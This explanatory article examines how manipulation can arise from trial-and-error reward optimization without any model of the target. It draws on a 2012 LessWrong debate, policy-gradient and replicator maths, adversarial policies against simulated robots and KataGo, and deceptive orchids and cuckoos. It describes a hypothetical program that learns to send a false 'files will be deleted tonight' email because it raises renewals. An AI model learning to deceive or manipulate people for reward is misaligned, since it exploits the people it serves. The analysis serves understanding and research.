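# Manipulation through feedback optimization without any explicit model of the target

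## What does it mean to manipulate someone without modelling their mind?

Manipulation through feedback optimization is influence that a system arrives at by trial and error. The system does something to a person, an animal or another machine, registers the response, and repeats the actions that were rewarded. It does not need to represent what the other party believes or wants. Biologists study the process in flowers and birds that fool other species, and psychologists study it in animals and small children. Computer scientists worry about it in recommender systems, which choose what people see next on a video site or news feed, and in language models that companies train on people's approval. Getting someone to do what you want seems to require understanding them, so it is not obvious how a process that understands nothing could acquire this ability.

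### The red light

In May 2012, commenters debated this question at length on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early argument about risks from AI. They were responding to *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), in which Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell criticised a small organisation that worked on those risks. A user called kalla724 doubted that a very intelligent program confined to a server could accomplish anything in the outside world. When someone replied with a link to a story, kalla724 objected that it put humans in the role of the AI. Humans have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict or explain what those others do. kalla724 questioned where a machine would get one and asked, "Absent a theory of mind, how would it ever be able to manipulate humans?"

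One commenter answered with examples of crude programs. A "Spam AI" could send emails promising large sums of money and collect advance fees. A "Beg AI" could tell strangers that it would die unless they paid for its servers. Another program could generate nonsensical e-books and sell them for 99 cents each. The commenter acknowledged that these examples show how a program might manipulate some human or other, but not how it could manipulate a particular one. The commenter also acknowledged assuming that getting a person to hand over money is enough to prove manipulation.

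A sceptic replied that a program without theory of mind might well carry out any trick on the list, but it would not understand why the trick worked, let alone which variations might work better. The sceptic also asked how such a program would discover that these tricks were profitable, and the commenter who had proposed the machines admitted to having no answer. This is a real flaw in the examples. The Spam AI was thought up by a human who knows that people are greedy and hopeful, so the programmer supplied the theory of mind that the program lacked. In a clean case of manipulation without theory of mind, the program would have to find the trick itself through feedback.

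The better argument came from a user called Thomblake, who described two ways of getting a man named Steve to give more to charity. One agent knows Steve believes that a red light blinking before 9 AM is a message from God that he has not been doing enough for charity, so it can predict that he will give more if it shows him such a light. A second agent knows nothing about God or Steve's conscience. It only has a record showing that Steve has given 20% more on days when he saw a red light blinking before 9 AM, but it can make the same prediction and blink the same light. Thomblake argued that any optimizer has to register that some states of affairs lead to others, and that it can do so without labelling any of them "lying" or "manipulating humans".

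The second agent needs to control the lights itself, which the example doesn't mention. A record of lights and donations could mislead it if something else, such as a religious holiday, brought out both the lights and the generosity. The agent can rule that out by working the switch on mornings it picks at random, and it still needs no idea of what goes on in Steve's head.

Another commenter asked how the two agents differ if both get the money. If a system predicts everything that Steve will do and say, and two observers disagree about whether it has a theory of mind, the commenter wanted to know what they disagree about apart from which English phrase to use. Thomblake answered that they disagree about the form of the system's underlying model. The commenter then asked whether the agent with the 20% record might also predict that Steve, if asked why he gave, would mention a message from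 God. Thomblake thought that possible, but agreed that it is not helpful to deny theory of mind to a system that can predict what people will report about their own beliefs and intentions. Given that concession, one can check the claim that a system has no theory of mind, because the claim implies that there are some predictions about Steve the system cannot make.

Suppose Steve's priest tells him that God does not communicate by lamp. The agent that knows about Steve's belief can infer that the light will stop working. The agent with the record will keep blinking it until enough mornings have passed without a donation. But the agent with the record can also have the advantage. If Steve actually gives because the light reminds him of his late father, the first agent's inferences about God will lead it to wrong predictions, while the other agent's 20% figure stays accurate.

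An agent with no idea why the red light works can still try an amber one, or a red one at seven, and keep whichever brings in more. It will find better variants if it can tolerate the failures. A participant in the thread similarly allowed that an AI with unlimited computing power and the ability to run experiments could eventually figure out how humans think. The important questions were how long that would take, how obvious the experiments would be, and how much the AI already knew. The sceptic was right that ignorance is a disadvantage, but the remark about variations did not show that it makes manipulation impossible.

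### Working definitions

The *target* is the person, animal or system whose responses the influencer exploits. A *policy* is the learned or inherited rule that determines what a system does in each situation, such as "blink the light before nine". *Feedback optimization* is any process that varies behaviour, scores it by the response it gets and keeps what scores well. A shop does this when it shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and keeps the one that sells more. Natural selection is another example, with reproduction as the score.

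*Manipulation* here means influence that serves the influencer's objective by exploiting how the target responds instead of giving the target good reasons. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines manipulation by AI systems whose designers did not want it, and sorts existing definitions along four axes: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. A system has an incentive, roughly, if the behaviour raises its reward in training. The definition used here has a similar condition, that the influence must serve an objective, but it leaves open whether manipulation requires intent, which philosophers and lawyers dispute.

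Manipulation also does not require harm. Changing the default answer on an organ-donor form changes many people's choices because keeping the default takes less effort. Many people think the result is good, but the new default still works by exploiting inertia. Steve's charity may also be excellent. Some cases are unclear under the definition. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may give a smoker no new information, yet Carroll and colleagues note that such pictures do not clearly seem manipulative. One could say that the pictures make a good reason vivid, or that they bypass reasons altogether.

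Manipulation is usually covert. Carroll and colleagues suggest that covertness is probably a prerequisite, because someone who knows about an attempt to influence them and meaningfully assents to it has been persuaded, while someone who knows and does not assent has been coerced. Coercion leaves a person's judgement intact but removes acceptable options until only one remains. The red light case is covert too. Steve sees the light but does not know who controls it, and if he found out, the trick would presumably fail.

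*Deception* is narrower than manipulation, since one can manipulate people with the truth. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real, recent plane crashes. They also report broad agreement that deception involves an intention to give the receiver a belief that the sender thinks is false. On that definition, a system that represents nobody's beliefs cannot deceive anyone, whatever it does. For such systems the useful concept is *functional deception*, a signal that misleads its receiver and persists because misleading the receiver benefits the sender, regardless of what the sender thinks. If someone blinks a light at Steve to get the donations, the light is functional deception even when a timer controls it.

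### Four grades of what a manipulator may hold

There are intermediate levels between a bare habit and a full understanding of another person, so "has a theory of mind" or "has none" is too coarse a distinction. Four grades are enough for most purposes, and their ordering is this reference's own. The terms "associative" and "causal" theory of mind come from *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which compared people with a language model as persuaders.

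At minimum, a manipulator needs only a policy that has persisted because it worked. A dog whimpers beside the dinner table because whimpering has brought scraps before. Dogs may well understand more than that, but the rule "at the table, whimper" would be enough to produce the behaviour and get the scraps. The rule contains no forecast, so nobody could use it to work out what would happen if the dog barked instead or rested its chin on somebody's knee. Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022) count this among the less demanding alternatives to theory of mind. They call it model-free reinforcement, in which an action grows stronger or weaker according to its past effects on other people.

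A behavioural model predicts what the target will do in response to an action, without referring to mental states. For example, an online shop's software might estimate that a customer who abandons a full basket is more likely to return for a 10% voucher that evening than for free delivery the next morning. The shop can use the model to compare the two offers before sending either, and can reuse it for a new purpose, such as finding customers who would have come back without a voucher. Thomblake's second agent has a behavioural model if it uses the 20% as a prediction, but only a policy if it has merely fallen into the habit of blinking the light.

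Moore and colleagues define associative theory of mind as a set of predictive mappings from mental-state cues to behaviour. A car salesman may have learned that customers who keep glancing back at the price are anxious, and that anxious customers sign when he throws in a warranty. He doesn't know what they are anxious about or why a warranty should settle them; he uses "anxious" as a label for a set of signs that tends to precede a certain kind of sale. It can be hard to tell this apart from real insight by observing behaviour. In the best-known test of theory of mind, a girl called Sally puts a marble in a basket, someone moves it to a box while she is not watching, and the person taking the test has to say where she will look. Moore and colleagues point out that the rule that people look for things where they last saw them gives the right answer without attributing any belief to Sally.

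A causal theory of mind treats beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour, so changing them should change the behaviour. Moore and colleagues, following Ho and colleagues, use the term "planning theory of mind" for the ability to use such a theory to decide what to say or do in an interaction. In their example, someone trying to persuade a person to adopt a vegan diet finds out whether the person values animal welfare, cares about the environment or spends a lot of time cooking, either by asking or by inferring it from what the person says, and then picks a suitable argument. This is not manipulative in itself, since the argument may be good and honestly presented, but a manipulator could use the same ability to work out which fear to exploit.

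A causal model also has a structure that a list of associations lacks. In *How to Change a Mind*, Wu, Schulz and Saxe argue that getting someone to act requires instilling both the relevant belief and the relevant desire, whereas removing either should be enough to stop them. Steve gives because he believes the light is a message and wants to do what God asks. An agent that understood this would foresee that its trick could fail if the priest's remark about lamps undid the belief or a loss of faith undid the desire. It could also see that a man who shares Steve's faith but attaches no meaning to red lights would need some teaching first. Ho and colleagues make the point more generally by connecting theory of mind with planning novel interventions and predicting their effects.

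Some strategies fall between these grades. Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2025) describe one called factive mindreading. A factive mindreader keeps track of which facts in its own model of the world another agent also knows, without modelling the world as that agent sees it. A card player needs only this to remember that her opponent has not seen the queen of spades. Factive mindreading is less demanding than fully modelling somebody's beliefs, and it is enough for many purposes, but it would not fully capture Steve's thinking. The agent could register that Steve has seen the light, but not that he believes it comes from God, because that is not a fact in the agent's own model.

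A manipulator can hold several of these grades at once, and people generally do. The grades do not rank manipulators by success. A whimper may get more food from the table than a well-reasoned appeal would.

### Necessary, helpful, or there anyway

The 2012 commenters were arguing about three questions, and they often mistook an answer to one for an answer to another. Kalla724 asked whether manipulation requires theory of mind. One clear case of manipulation without it is enough to show that it isn't required, at least for that kind of target and trick. Showing that it is required in some cases would take a target that can't be manipulated any other way.

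The sceptic's remark about variations concerns whether theory of mind helps a manipulator. To answer that, we can compare how many failures manipulators with and without it need before they succeed, how well their tricks work on strangers, and what happens when the target changes. Theory of mind could be very useful even if manipulation is possible without it, though it may add little when all the targets fall for the same trick, as may be the case with spam.

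A system may also develop a model of the target on its own. The participant who thought that an AI with enough experiments could figure out how humans think was describing a system that starts with no theory of mind and ends up with one. If that happens in practice, the fact that nobody built a model of people into a system is poor evidence that it has none. Whether it has one also depends on what counts as a model. An explicit model is a separate representation that the system can consult, like the shop's forecasts. An implicit model exists only as information about the target built into the policy. For example, the dog's whimper fits the family's soft-heartedness, although the dog may have nothing in its head that represents that trait.

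Whether manipulating people requires understanding them is a separate question from whether a particular system understands them, and confusing the two leads to bad inferences. One is that a system must understand people because it manipulates them, which does not follow if manipulation is possible without understanding. Another is that a system has no understanding because manipulation does not require it, when the system may have acquired that understanding through trial and error.

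## How does trial and error find a way to exploit a target?

Suppose an online file storage company emails customers whose subscriptions are about to run out. A program writes the emails by splicing together sentences from old ones. One email gives the renewal date and price, and 5% of recipients renew. Another includes the line "Your files will be deleted tonight", which the program copied from a notice to people who had closed their accounts. The line is false for these customers, because the company would keep their files for another year, and 8% of them renew. The program has no information about what customers believe or fear. These made-up numbers are enough to work out how the misleading email takes over and how long that takes.

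### The loop

Feedback optimization needs variation, a response, a score and a way to keep what scores well. In this example, splicing produces different emails, and customers respond by renewing or not. The program scores a renewal as 1 and anything else as 0, then sends more of whichever email scored better.

The customers affect the program only through the score. The program records a 1 for a woman who renews in a panic about her wedding photographs, and also for a woman who was going to renew anyway. It records a 0 for the man who saw through the threat and for the man who never opened the email. If someone replaced the customers with two slot machines that paid out 5% and 8% of the time, the program would do the same thing.

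In the 2012 debate, a human who understood greed came up with the Spam AI's trick. In this case, nobody thought of frightening customers, although the program depends on sentences that people wrote for honest purposes.

The loop doesn't need a computer either. In the early 1960s the British researcher Donald Michie built a noughts-and-crosses player out of matchboxes, one for each position, with a different colour of bead for each possible move. The operator chose each move by drawing a bead at random from the box for the current position. After the game, the operator added beads to the boxes used or removed some, depending on the result. The machine could improve against an opponent even though no box contained any information about the opponent.

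The psychologist B. F. Skinner argued in *Selection by Consequences* (1981) that natural selection, the shaping of an individual's behaviour and the evolution of cultures all involve the same kind of causation. He thought it occurred only in living things and in machines they make. The update rules for selection and for learning match quite exactly.

### Three rules for keeping what works

Under selection, the program divides each week's emails among the versions in proportion to the renewals each earned the week before, so a week is like one generation. The odds of the misleading email (its share divided by the honest one's share) then grow by a factor of 8/5, or 1.6, every week. If it starts as 1 email in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999, it makes up about 10% of the emails after ten weeks, 54% after fifteen, and 92% after twenty.

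Biologists describe this process in continuous time with the replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses variant i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast that share changes. The variant's average success is fᵢ, and f̄ is the average success of all variants, weighted by their shares. A variant's share grows if it does better than average and shrinks if it does worse. This kind of selection produced the tricks that orchids and cuckoos use.

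With only two variants the equation becomes simpler. Let x be the share of the misleading email, so that the honest one has 1 − x. Average success is then 0.08x + 0.05(1 − x), which falls short of 0.08 by 0.03(1 − x), and so:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(0.08 − 0.05)

The change is proportional to the product of the two shares and the difference in success, so it is slow at the beginning, when few copies of the misleading email exist to multiply, and at the end, when few honest emails are left to replace. The weekly version also divides by average success, which affects the speed but not the direction. The equation leaves out luck. If a variant begins as a single copy and leaves 1.6 copies on average, with the usual random scatter, its line dies out about 36% of the time.

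The program could also learn after every email. Its problem is then a multi-armed bandit, the standard name for a repeated choice between options whose payoffs the chooser doesn't know. (A "one-armed bandit" is a slot machine.) One of the simplest rules for it, which goes back to work by the economist John Cross in 1973, adjusts the probability p of sending the misleading email:

after a misleading email: p ← p + αR(1 − p)

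after an honest email: p ← p − αRp

The arrow means "becomes". R is the reward, 1 for a renewal and 0 otherwise, and α is the step size, a small number that sets how much one reply can change p. If p is 0.5 and α is 0.01, a renewal after the misleading email raises p to 0.505, a renewal after the honest one lowers it to 0.495, and no renewal after either leaves it at 0.5.

The average change in p is the sum of each possible step multiplied by how often it happens. The program sends the misleading email with probability p, that email succeeds 8% of the time, and each success adds α(1 − p) to p. It sends the honest one with probability 1 − p, that email succeeds 5% of the time, and each success subtracts αp from p. The total is αp(1 − p)(0.08 − 0.05), which is the replicator equation again, multiplied by the step size α. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) gives the general result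 that, in two-player games, the path of Cross's rule converges to that of the replicator equation as α shrinks towards zero.

When a neural network learns from rewards, it often does so by some version of a policy-gradient update. Companies have trained many language models on human approval in this way. In its basic form the update is:

θ ← θ + α (R − b) ∇ log π(a | s; θ)

The policy is made of adjustable numbers, θ, and a large network has billions of them. The situation is s and the action taken is a, so π(a | s; θ) is the probability that the policy gives to a in s. The gradient, ∇, is the direction of change in θ that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. R is again the reward, α is the step size, and b is a baseline such as the average recent reward. An action becomes more likely in similar situations if its reward is above the baseline, and less likely if it is below.

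This update has no term for the target, even when the interaction is long. Suppose the program exchanges ten messages with a customer. The probability of the whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of the program's messages and the customer's replies. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The customer's part of the sum does not depend on θ, so its gradient is zero. Stanford University's *Policy Gradients* shows this for environments in general. The customer's replies become part of the situation s that the policy reacts to next, but the program can learn to persuade a customer without any formula for how customers reply.

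For the two emails, let θ be the logarithm of the odds of sending the misleading one. The gradient is then 1 − p after a misleading email and −p after an honest one. When we average as before, the baseline cancels, and the expected change in θ is αp(1 − p)(0.08 − 0.05).

Under selection, this same expression gave the change in the share, but here it gives the change in the log-odds. The log-odds grow at a constant rate under the replicator equation, but under the plain policy gradient they hardly move while a trick is rare. With the same step size, an email that starts at 1 in 1,000 takes roughly 150 times as long to reach one half under the policy gradient.

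Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, traced a failure of policy-gradient learning to this extra factor. Their learner played a coin-matching game against an opponent who showed heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. By the time the opponent switched, the learner had almost stopped playing tails, so it was slow to start again. A variant called the natural gradient corrects for how strongly θ affects the probabilities at each point. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that this variant recovers the replicator equation exactly.

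### When the search succeeds

How many people does it take to tell a 5% email from an 8% one? In an ordinary A/B test, which sends each version to a random group and compares the results, the number per group is about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.03² ≈ 1,055

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The middle bracket measures how much individual replies vary, and 0.03 is the difference in success. Testing twenty messages takes about 21,000 people, and more after correcting for the greater chance of a fluke across twenty comparisons. A company with millions of customers can easily test that many. A con artist who works face to face and approaches two strangers a day would need almost thirty years, so a good model of the target helps him much more.

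Small improvements take many people to detect, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. Telling 5% from 5.5% takes about 31,000 people per message. The update rules above change a little after every reply or every generation, without first collecting that much evidence. On average they move towards the better option, but they can lose a good variant through bad luck.

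Running many trials helps only if the average response stays fairly stable, though individual customers can be unpredictable. In the example, the misleading email's advantage of 0.03 can shrink but must stay above zero for the several months that the email is spreading. Customers who find their files intact the next morning may ignore the next threat. If enough of them do, the email's success rate drops below 5% and the same rule starts to remove it.

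For the manipulation to be profitable, failures also have to cost little. Even the misleading email fails 92% of the time. If a renewal brings in $30, the misleading email earns $2.40 on average and the honest one $1.50, a gain of 90 cents per email. If one misleading email in a thousand leads to a legal bill of more than $900, that gain is gone. But the program will keep sending the misleading email unless someone includes legal bills in its score.

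A lot depends on what the score counts. Suppose the program waits a month and counts only the renewals that customers have not cancelled for a refund, and nobody who got the honest email asks for one. The misleading email then loses its advantage once more than 37.5% of the people who renewed after getting it ask for their money back, because 62.5% of 8% is 5%. The search would still be blind, but it would select the honest email, at least in this case. Scoring later does not help if customers never discover the lie.

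### Odd tricks and dead ends

A psychologist who designs renewal emails will start from a theory of why people renew and test the few messages that the theory makes plausible. She might try a deadline, or a line about how many other customers have renewed. She is unlikely to send the same email twice with a typo in the second subject line. If the splicing program happened to do that and 9% of people renewed, it would keep the typo. Most of what the program tries is useless, but because it doesn't need to explain why a trick works, it can keep tricks that work for reasons nobody has thought of, including ones that look stupid.

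Trial and error can also get stuck. For example, an honest email might get 5% of people to renew, while one laid out like an invoice gets 3%, one from "Accounts Department" gets 4%, and one with both features gets 12%. A program that starts with the honest email and changes one thing at a time will reject both changes, because each lowers the renewal rate on its own. It is at a local optimum, where every small change makes the result worse even though a better option exists further away. Someone who knew that busy people pay official-looking bills without reading them could go straight to the combination.

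A program can get past this by trying several changes at once, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty possible changes make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. If each test needs 1,055 people, testing every pair takes about 200,000 people and testing every set of three takes about 1.2 million. Trial and error therefore works best where a series of small improvements leads to the exploit. Otherwise somebody has to create such a series, for instance by letting the system practise on easier targets.

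### Winning by lying down

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) describes a search of this kind against simulated robots that other researchers had trained to play games. The robots had learned through self-play, in which agents improve by playing against versions of each other. In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner so that it could no longer learn, then trained a new blocker from scratch. The blocker received a reward only at the end of each game, positive if it won and negative if it lost or drew.

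When the runner's policy is held fixed, the two-player game becomes a single-player problem for the blocker. The runner's behavior is then part of the blocker's environment, like gravity and friction, and the blocker can learn to use it in the same way. The training method estimated future reward but did not predict the runner's moves. This blocker belongs to the lowest of the four grades of manipulator, a policy that persists because it worked.

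The new blocker trained for less than 3% as many time steps as the runner. It won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without touching it.

Strange behaviour alone was not enough to confuse a runner that had only met normal opponents. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, so the new blocker's particular posture mattered. Gleave and colleagues also tested whether the posture worked through what the runner saw. They gave the runner a fixed, typical reading in place of the blocker's real position, and this blinded runner beat the new blocker in 99% of games. Against a normal blocker, blinding the runner raised the blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%. The new blocker had therefore learned to exploit the same information that helped the runner in ordinary play.

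The method did not always work. In a sumo game, a player loses by falling, so the attacker could not win by lying down and learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One target fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. The attacker won only 62% and 45% of games against two other targets, less than ordinary opponents did. It also did poorly against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suspect this is because the attacker had fewer joints to move, so it could show the target fewer odd poses. That seems plausible, but the two kinds of robot differ in other ways too.

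When the researchers trained the runner against the blocker that lay down, the blocker's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. They then ran the search again on the retrained runner and found a new blocker that won at least as often as the old one. The new blocker lay where the runner would trip over it, so the retraining may have protected the runner against the visual trick but not against a cruder one.

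### What followed

These robots were not very good at their games, but such tricks can also work against very strong players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested an attacker against KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet lost to human amateurs. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. People had used and studied KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

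This is a less clear case of manipulation without a model, because the attacker planned its moves by using a copy of KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It therefore had a very accurate behavioural model of its target, though one that made no reference to beliefs or desires. The experiment also shows how much trial and error depends on a gradual path to success. A beginner playing random moves loses practically every game against KataGo and so gets almost no useful feedback from the score. Wang and colleagues therefore started the attacker against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones whenever it won often enough.

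Humans could learn the attack too. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. In ordinary play, bots have the advantage. When the world number one, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, he had a two-stone handicap in his favour, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). A month later the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), reported a livestream in which the champion Ke Jie said that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", a method he said came from setting very weak AIs against strong ones. His description fits the ring attack, though he didn't name it.

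Defending against a known attack has proved much easier than defending against the search that produces attacks. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was the ring positions that KataGo's developer had added to its training. The original attacker never beat this version, but won 92% of games after further training. The second was nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender. A newly trained attacker still beat the resulting KataGo in 81% of games, and training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. The third, replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, did not remove the weakness either.

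The defences had some effect, since the attacker that won 81% of its games won only 4% when the defender searched eight times as much before each move. The attacker also did poorly in three of the nine rounds, but a later attacker beat those same defenders, so Tseng and colleagues think the earlier one had got stuck at a local optimum. One attacker's low success rate is therefore weak evidence that a target is safe.

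Researchers have since used trained attackers to measure how exploitable a system is. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes attackers trained on a small version of liar's poker, a bluffing game. They did well against an agent with little training, but worse as the agent trained for longer. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an attacker eventually won more than half its games against agents from every training method compared. The same kind of search also finds failures of cooperation. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports on an agent that scored 240 in a cooking game with a copy of itself, but only 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. The agent relied on its partner to walk round it clockwise, and the new partner didn't, so the two blocked each other.

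In the robot and Go experiments, the target was frozen while the attacker practised on it, so the way it responded did not change. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a target might do better if it kept learning during the attack, because a trick could then stop working before the attacker had finished learning it.

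## How do orchids and cuckoos deceive?

Orchids that fool bees and cuckoos that fool other birds exploit responses that may change, unlike those of the frozen targets in the robot and Go experiments, because bees and birds learn during their lives and their species evolve. In both cases the search process is natural selection, with mutation and the reshuffling of genes varying the scent of a flower or the markings on an egg. The results are clear cases of functional deception, since an orchid has no brain and cannot think about bees.

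### The bee and the flower

Female bees and wasps often attract males with a scent, and males respond to the scent of their own species without having to learn it. Orchids of the European genus *Ophrys* exploit this response. *Speciation, pattern recognition and the maximization of pollination* (Paulus, 2019) describes the sequence. A male searching for a mate follows the flower's scent from a distance. At close range, the same scent triggers an attempt to mate with the flower's lip, a large lower petal that in many species is dark and hairy like a female bee. While he tries, packets of pollen stick to his head or the tip of his abdomen, depending on the orchid. If another flower fools him later, he leaves some of the pollen on it. He gets neither a mate nor nectar, but the orchid can produce many seeds. A single seed capsule of the mirror orchid, *Ophrys speculum*, holds about 120,000.

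Scent matters most. Vereecken (2011) describes males that approached flowers hidden behind mesh or velvet, and males that tried to mate with small plastic beads carrying the right compounds. But an *Ophrys* flower can give off more than a hundred compounds, and for years chemists did not know which ones mattered. To find out for the early spider orchid, *Ophrys sphegodes*, Paulus and his colleagues separated the scents of the flower and the female bee into their compounds, passed these over a male's antenna and recorded its electrical response. The antenna responded to 16 compounds that the flower and the female had in common. In the field, males made mating movements when offered a mixture of just those 16.

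A plant whose scent draws slightly more male pollinators sets more seed, so its genes become more common, as the replicator equation describes. The males' choices can also affect traits other than scent. Paulus and a colleague presented mirror orchids to their wasp pollinators at heights of 5, 10 and 15 cm. These wasps search for females just above the soil, and they landed most often on the lowest flowers. In wild populations, too, the lowest flowers set the most fruit.

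The males learn from being fooled. When Paulus put a potted orchid where about a dozen males were patrolling, nearly all of them tried to mate with its flowers, but they lost interest within 15 to 30 minutes. A new plant of the same species attracted them again at once, but a plant they had already met did not. They had apparently learned to recognise individual plants, much as males of some bees recognise a female that has rejected them. Orchids of the same species differ in scent and markings, so a male that avoids one plant can still be deceived by the next. This helps the orchid, because he then carries its pollen to a different plant rather than back to the one it came from. Learning did eventually protect the males, which stopped responding altogether after two or three new plants.

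Males could also evolve to be choosier, but a choosier male will sometimes reject a real female. Lehtonen (2014), in *Sexual deception*, modelled this trade-off and found that mimicry can evolve and persist under a wide range of conditions. Based on the model, signals that take few resources to produce, such as scents, are probably easier to exploit than visual ornaments that take many.

### Starting from wax

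Blind search has trouble finding a trick that needs many changes at once. A match in 16 compounds looks like such a trick, but it is less surprising if the plant already made similar compounds. In many *Ophrys* species the key compounds are alkenes, hydrocarbons also found in the waxy coating that slows water loss from plants and insects. Schiestl and Cozzolino (2008), in *Evolution of sexual mimicry in the orchid subtribe orchidinae*, analysed the flowers of 20 related orchid species, most of which do not rely on male bees, and found alkenes in 18, though in some cases only traces. Given the species' family tree, the simplest explanation was that their common ancestor already made alkenes and two species later lost them.

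The amount of alkenes varies widely between orchid species. The lip of *Orchis mascula*, which female bees pollinate while looking for food, carried about 2 billionths of a gram, and the lip of the early spider orchid carried 380 billionths. The four species that depend mainly on male bees produced more alkenes than the others, and more kinds of them. An early step towards deception may therefore have been just producing more of an existing wax ingredient. Comparing living species can't show the order of events directly, and parts of the family tree are uncertain, but the comparison makes a gradual path plausible.

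Males of many bee species already used alkenes to find females, so the orchid only had to produce enough of the right ones. Biologists call this *sensory exploitation*, in which a signal evolves to use a response that the receiver already has for some other reason.

Genetic work supports the idea that these deceptions evolved in small steps from existing genes. Slavković and Bendahmane (2025), in *Plants, Pollinators and Pheromones*, report that a change to one amino acid in one enzyme enabled an *Ophrys* orchid to mimic the scent of the bee *Colletes cunicularius*. A key gene for this kind of signal began as a duplicate of a gene for processing fats. The South African beetle daisy has petal spots that resemble female flies, and a gene associated with root hairs makes those spots more convincing to males.

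A small change in scent can also attract a different pollinator. Gervasi, Selosse and colleagues (2017), in *Floral scent and species divergence in a pair of sexually deceptive orchids*, dripped four compounds from one orchid onto the flowers of a close relative that wasps normally pollinate. The treated flowers attracted the first orchid's bee, and one bee tried to mate. A single attempt is weak evidence, but *Hybrid floral scent novelty drives pollinator shift in sexually deceptive orchids* describes a similar effect without added compounds. Random variation gave crosses between two *Ophrys* species a new scent, which attracted a third bee, *Andrena vaga*, more than either parent's scent did, although neither parent used that bee as a pollinator. The hybrids were mostly worse at attracting their parents' pollinators.

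Some of the chemistry may take place outside the plant. The Australian orchid *Cryptostylis ovata* depends on males of a single wasp species for pollination. To find out what attracts them, Phillips, van Kints and colleagues (2025), in *Pollination by sexual deception via pro‐pheromone mimicry?*, put scent on 3D-printed red plastic flowers. An acid from the orchid, used alone, drew 21 approaches but only one landing. Adding the flower's two main alkenes produced more landings and some mating attempts, but only with several milligrams, far more than seemed natural. The team then replaced the alkenes with aldehydes, which can form when alkenes react with oxygen in the air. With about a thousandth of the quantity, the wasps landed 27 times and tried to mate 8 times in 12 short trials, compared with 14 landings and 2 attempts in 19 trials of the alkene mixture.

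Phillips and colleagues therefore suggest that the orchid copies the alkenes that give rise to the female's scent, and that exposure to air turns them into the aldehydes that attract wasps. They have not yet ruled out that the flower makes the aldehydes itself. If they are right, selection kept the alkenes because wasps came to the flowers that produced them, and nothing in the plant had to represent the reaction that turns alkenes into aldehydes.

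### A copy that beats the original

A mimic can be more effective when it isn't an exact copy. The bee *Colletes cunicularius* pollinates the orchid *Ophrys exaltata*, whose scent is similar but not identical to that of the local female bees. In *The evolution of imperfect floral mimicry*, Vereecken and Schiestl (2008) found that male bees reacted more strongly to the orchid than to the local females. According to Science News' *Better than a local lady*, the study covered 15 populations, and males also preferred the scent of females from elsewhere to that of local ones. This preference might help them avoid mating with relatives. An orchid that smells like a female from elsewhere would then benefit from not matching the local scent exactly.

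This conflicts somewhat with Paulus, who calls the flower's scent identical to the female's. In his tests with the mirror orchid, unmated female wasps were no more attractive than the flowers. The species may differ, or the two scents may contain the same active compounds in different proportions, which can matter a lot. *The role of volatiles in plant communication* describes a pair of compounds that attracts one Australian wasp when mixed 10 to 1 and a different wasp when mixed 1 to 1.

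Selection favours a scent according to how males respond to it. Resemblance to a female matters only as far as it increases that response. If males respond more to a distorted copy, selection will favour the distortion, which a human forger trying to reproduce the female's scent exactly would miss.

### Eggs with signatures

Brood parasites are birds that lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave the owners, or hosts, to raise the chicks. Hosts that throw out odd-looking eggs avoid a lot of wasted work, and this selects for parasites whose eggs look like the host's. The African cuckoo's eggs have come to match its host's very closely. The host, the fork-tailed drongo, lays eggs that range from white to reddish-brown and may be plain, speckled or blotched.

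Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *When perfection isn't enough*, compared cuckoo and drongo eggs in Zambia. Their model of bird vision predicted that a drongo could not distinguish the two species' eggs by average background colour. A statistical classifier that used both colour and pattern identified the correct species for about two-thirds of the eggs, compared with half expected by chance. The researchers sometimes overlooked a cuckoo egg until it hatched.

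The drongos do better because each female lays one type of egg all her life, a kind of signature she can compare with a suspicious egg. To test how well this works, Lund and colleagues replaced one egg in each of 114 drongo nests with an egg from another drongo female, choosing a similar-looking one where they could. The owners rejected 76 of the replacements. Differences in overall pattern predicted rejection better than any single feature did, which makes sense if no single feature reliably distinguishes a cuckoo's egg from a drongo's.

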